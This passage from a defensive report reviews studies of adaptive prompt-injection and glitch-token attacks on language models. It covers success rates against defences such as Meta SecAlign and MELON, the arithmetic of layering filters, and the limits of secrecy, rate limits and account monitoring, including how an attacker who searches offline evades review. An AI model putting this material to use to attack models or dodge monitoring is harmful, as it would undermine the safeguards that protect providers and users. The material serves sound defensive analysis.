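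*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) also found that adaptive attacks succeed more often, though its numbers were less dramatic. It tested seven defences on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and the average success rate of the best attack rose from 21.7 per cent with fixed attacks to 41.8 per cent with adaptive ones. On Llama 3.1 8B, the gap was 11.5 percentage points. Adaptive attacks succeeded no more than 50 per cent of the time against several of the defences, including Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections. Nasr and colleagues had broken Meta SecAlign 96 per cent of the time. The tests differ in several ways, but the most likely reason for the lower rate is that the 2026 test used a weaker attacker. An adaptive test therefore gives only a minimum for what an attacker can achieve.

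*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) used a language model to develop attacks over hundreds of rounds and ran more than 20,000 of them against nine configurations. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that did not fail was a check in ordinary program code that looked for secrets in each response before the user saw it. Nothing leaked in 15,000 attacks. This kind of check works when the developer knows exactly what must not appear, such as a password, but it is much harder to write for harmful advice or a subtly wrong answer.

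None of these evaluations was about glitch tokens, and there seems to be no published test of GlitchPatch or the internal repairs against an adaptive attacker. Defenders against glitch tokens do have the advantage that a vocabulary is finite, so they can test every token in it, which is impossible for the English sentences used in readable attacks.

### What a second filter adds

If two filters each miss 10 per cent of attacks, it is tempting to multiply the rates and conclude that only 1 per cent get past both. The correct calculation is

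$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(A \text{ misses}) \times P(B \text{ misses} \mid A \text{ misses}) ,$$

and the second factor is 10 per cent only if the misses are independent. If each filter misses a share $p$ and their misses have a correlation of $\rho$, both miss a share $p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$.

| Correlation between misses | Attacks that pass both filters | Average attempts before one passes |
|---|---|---|
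| 0 | 1% | 100 |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 36 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 18 |
| 1 | 10% | 10 |

Filters that share a weakness tend to miss the same inputs. Two blocklists from the same detector miss the same tokens, and two classifiers trained on the same collection of known attacks will probably struggle with the same new ones. A second language model used as a moderator may not help enough either, because Tang and colleagues found that glitch tokens can affect moderation systems too.

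How well a combination of filters works depends on the attacker's inputs as well as the filters' design. A blocklist, a perplexity filter and a characters-per-token filter work in quite different ways, and their misses might be fairly independent against random gibberish. But if an attacker switches to polite English sentences made of common words, nearly every one gets past all three filters. Nasr and colleagues found that their attacks still worked against combinations of detectors.

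*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) argues that developers should add detection signals with different mechanisms instead of improving a single one, so that an attacker has to evade them all at once. For rare tokens, a sensible combination might be a check of input token IDs against a list, a repair inside or in front of the model, and a check on actions that does not use the input. A token missing from the list would get past the ID check and probably the repair, but its absence from the list would not help the attacker evade the check on actions.

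Gemini is one real example of layering. In the calendar test, the best readable attack succeeded 94.6 per cent of the time against the adversarially trained Gemini 2.5, and 10.8 per cent of the time against Gemini 2.0 with the warning. When Shi and colleagues combined the training with the warning, the attack succeeded 6.2 per cent of the time, less than the 10.2 per cent obtained by multiplying the two rates. The layers may have reinforced each other, or Gemini 2.5 may simply be better at following warnings. Testing the warning on a version of Gemini 2.5 without the adversarial training would have distinguished between these explanations.

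Extra filters also block more innocent messages. If two filters each block 1 per cent of innocent messages and their errors are unrelated, together they block almost 2 per cent.

### Secrecy, rate limits and monitoring

Keeping the defence secret helps a little. MELON, one of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke, runs the model a second time with a hidden dummy request and checks whether it takes the same actions. Their attack succeeded 76 per cent of the time without knowledge of the method and 95 per cent with it. Keeping the vocabulary secret does not help much either. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (2023) shows how someone who can only send queries can reconstruct a model's vocabulary, and the recovered tokens include famous glitch tokens. It makes more sense to limit what each refusal reveals, because an attacker who learns which token was blocked knows which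 one to replace.

Rate limits work best against slow searches. The best random-token attack on Gemini 2.0 with sample injections in its prompt took 175,263 queries to develop, while the best readable attack took 1,620. At 100 queries a day, the random-token attack would take 4.8 years and the readable one 16 days. Simple random changes to the spelling and capitals of one weak injection raised its success rate on new conversations from 4 to 32 per cent in 100 queries. Rate limits also don't stop an attacker who practises on a downloaded copy of an open model, which is the natural way to look for leftover glitch tokens.

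A filter that is too weak to block messages can still help a provider monitor accounts. Suppose a filter flags 10 per cent of attack attempts and 1 per cent of innocent messages, and the provider reviews any account with at least five flags in 50 messages. If the flags are independent, this rule picks out 57 per cent of attackers who make 50 attempts and only about one innocent user in 6,900. In practice the flags cluster, because a programmer who works with odd strings all day will trigger the filter repeatedly, so the reviewer needs to see what the messages contain before suspending anyone. An attacker who has done all the searching elsewhere may need to send only one message, which is too few to trigger a review.
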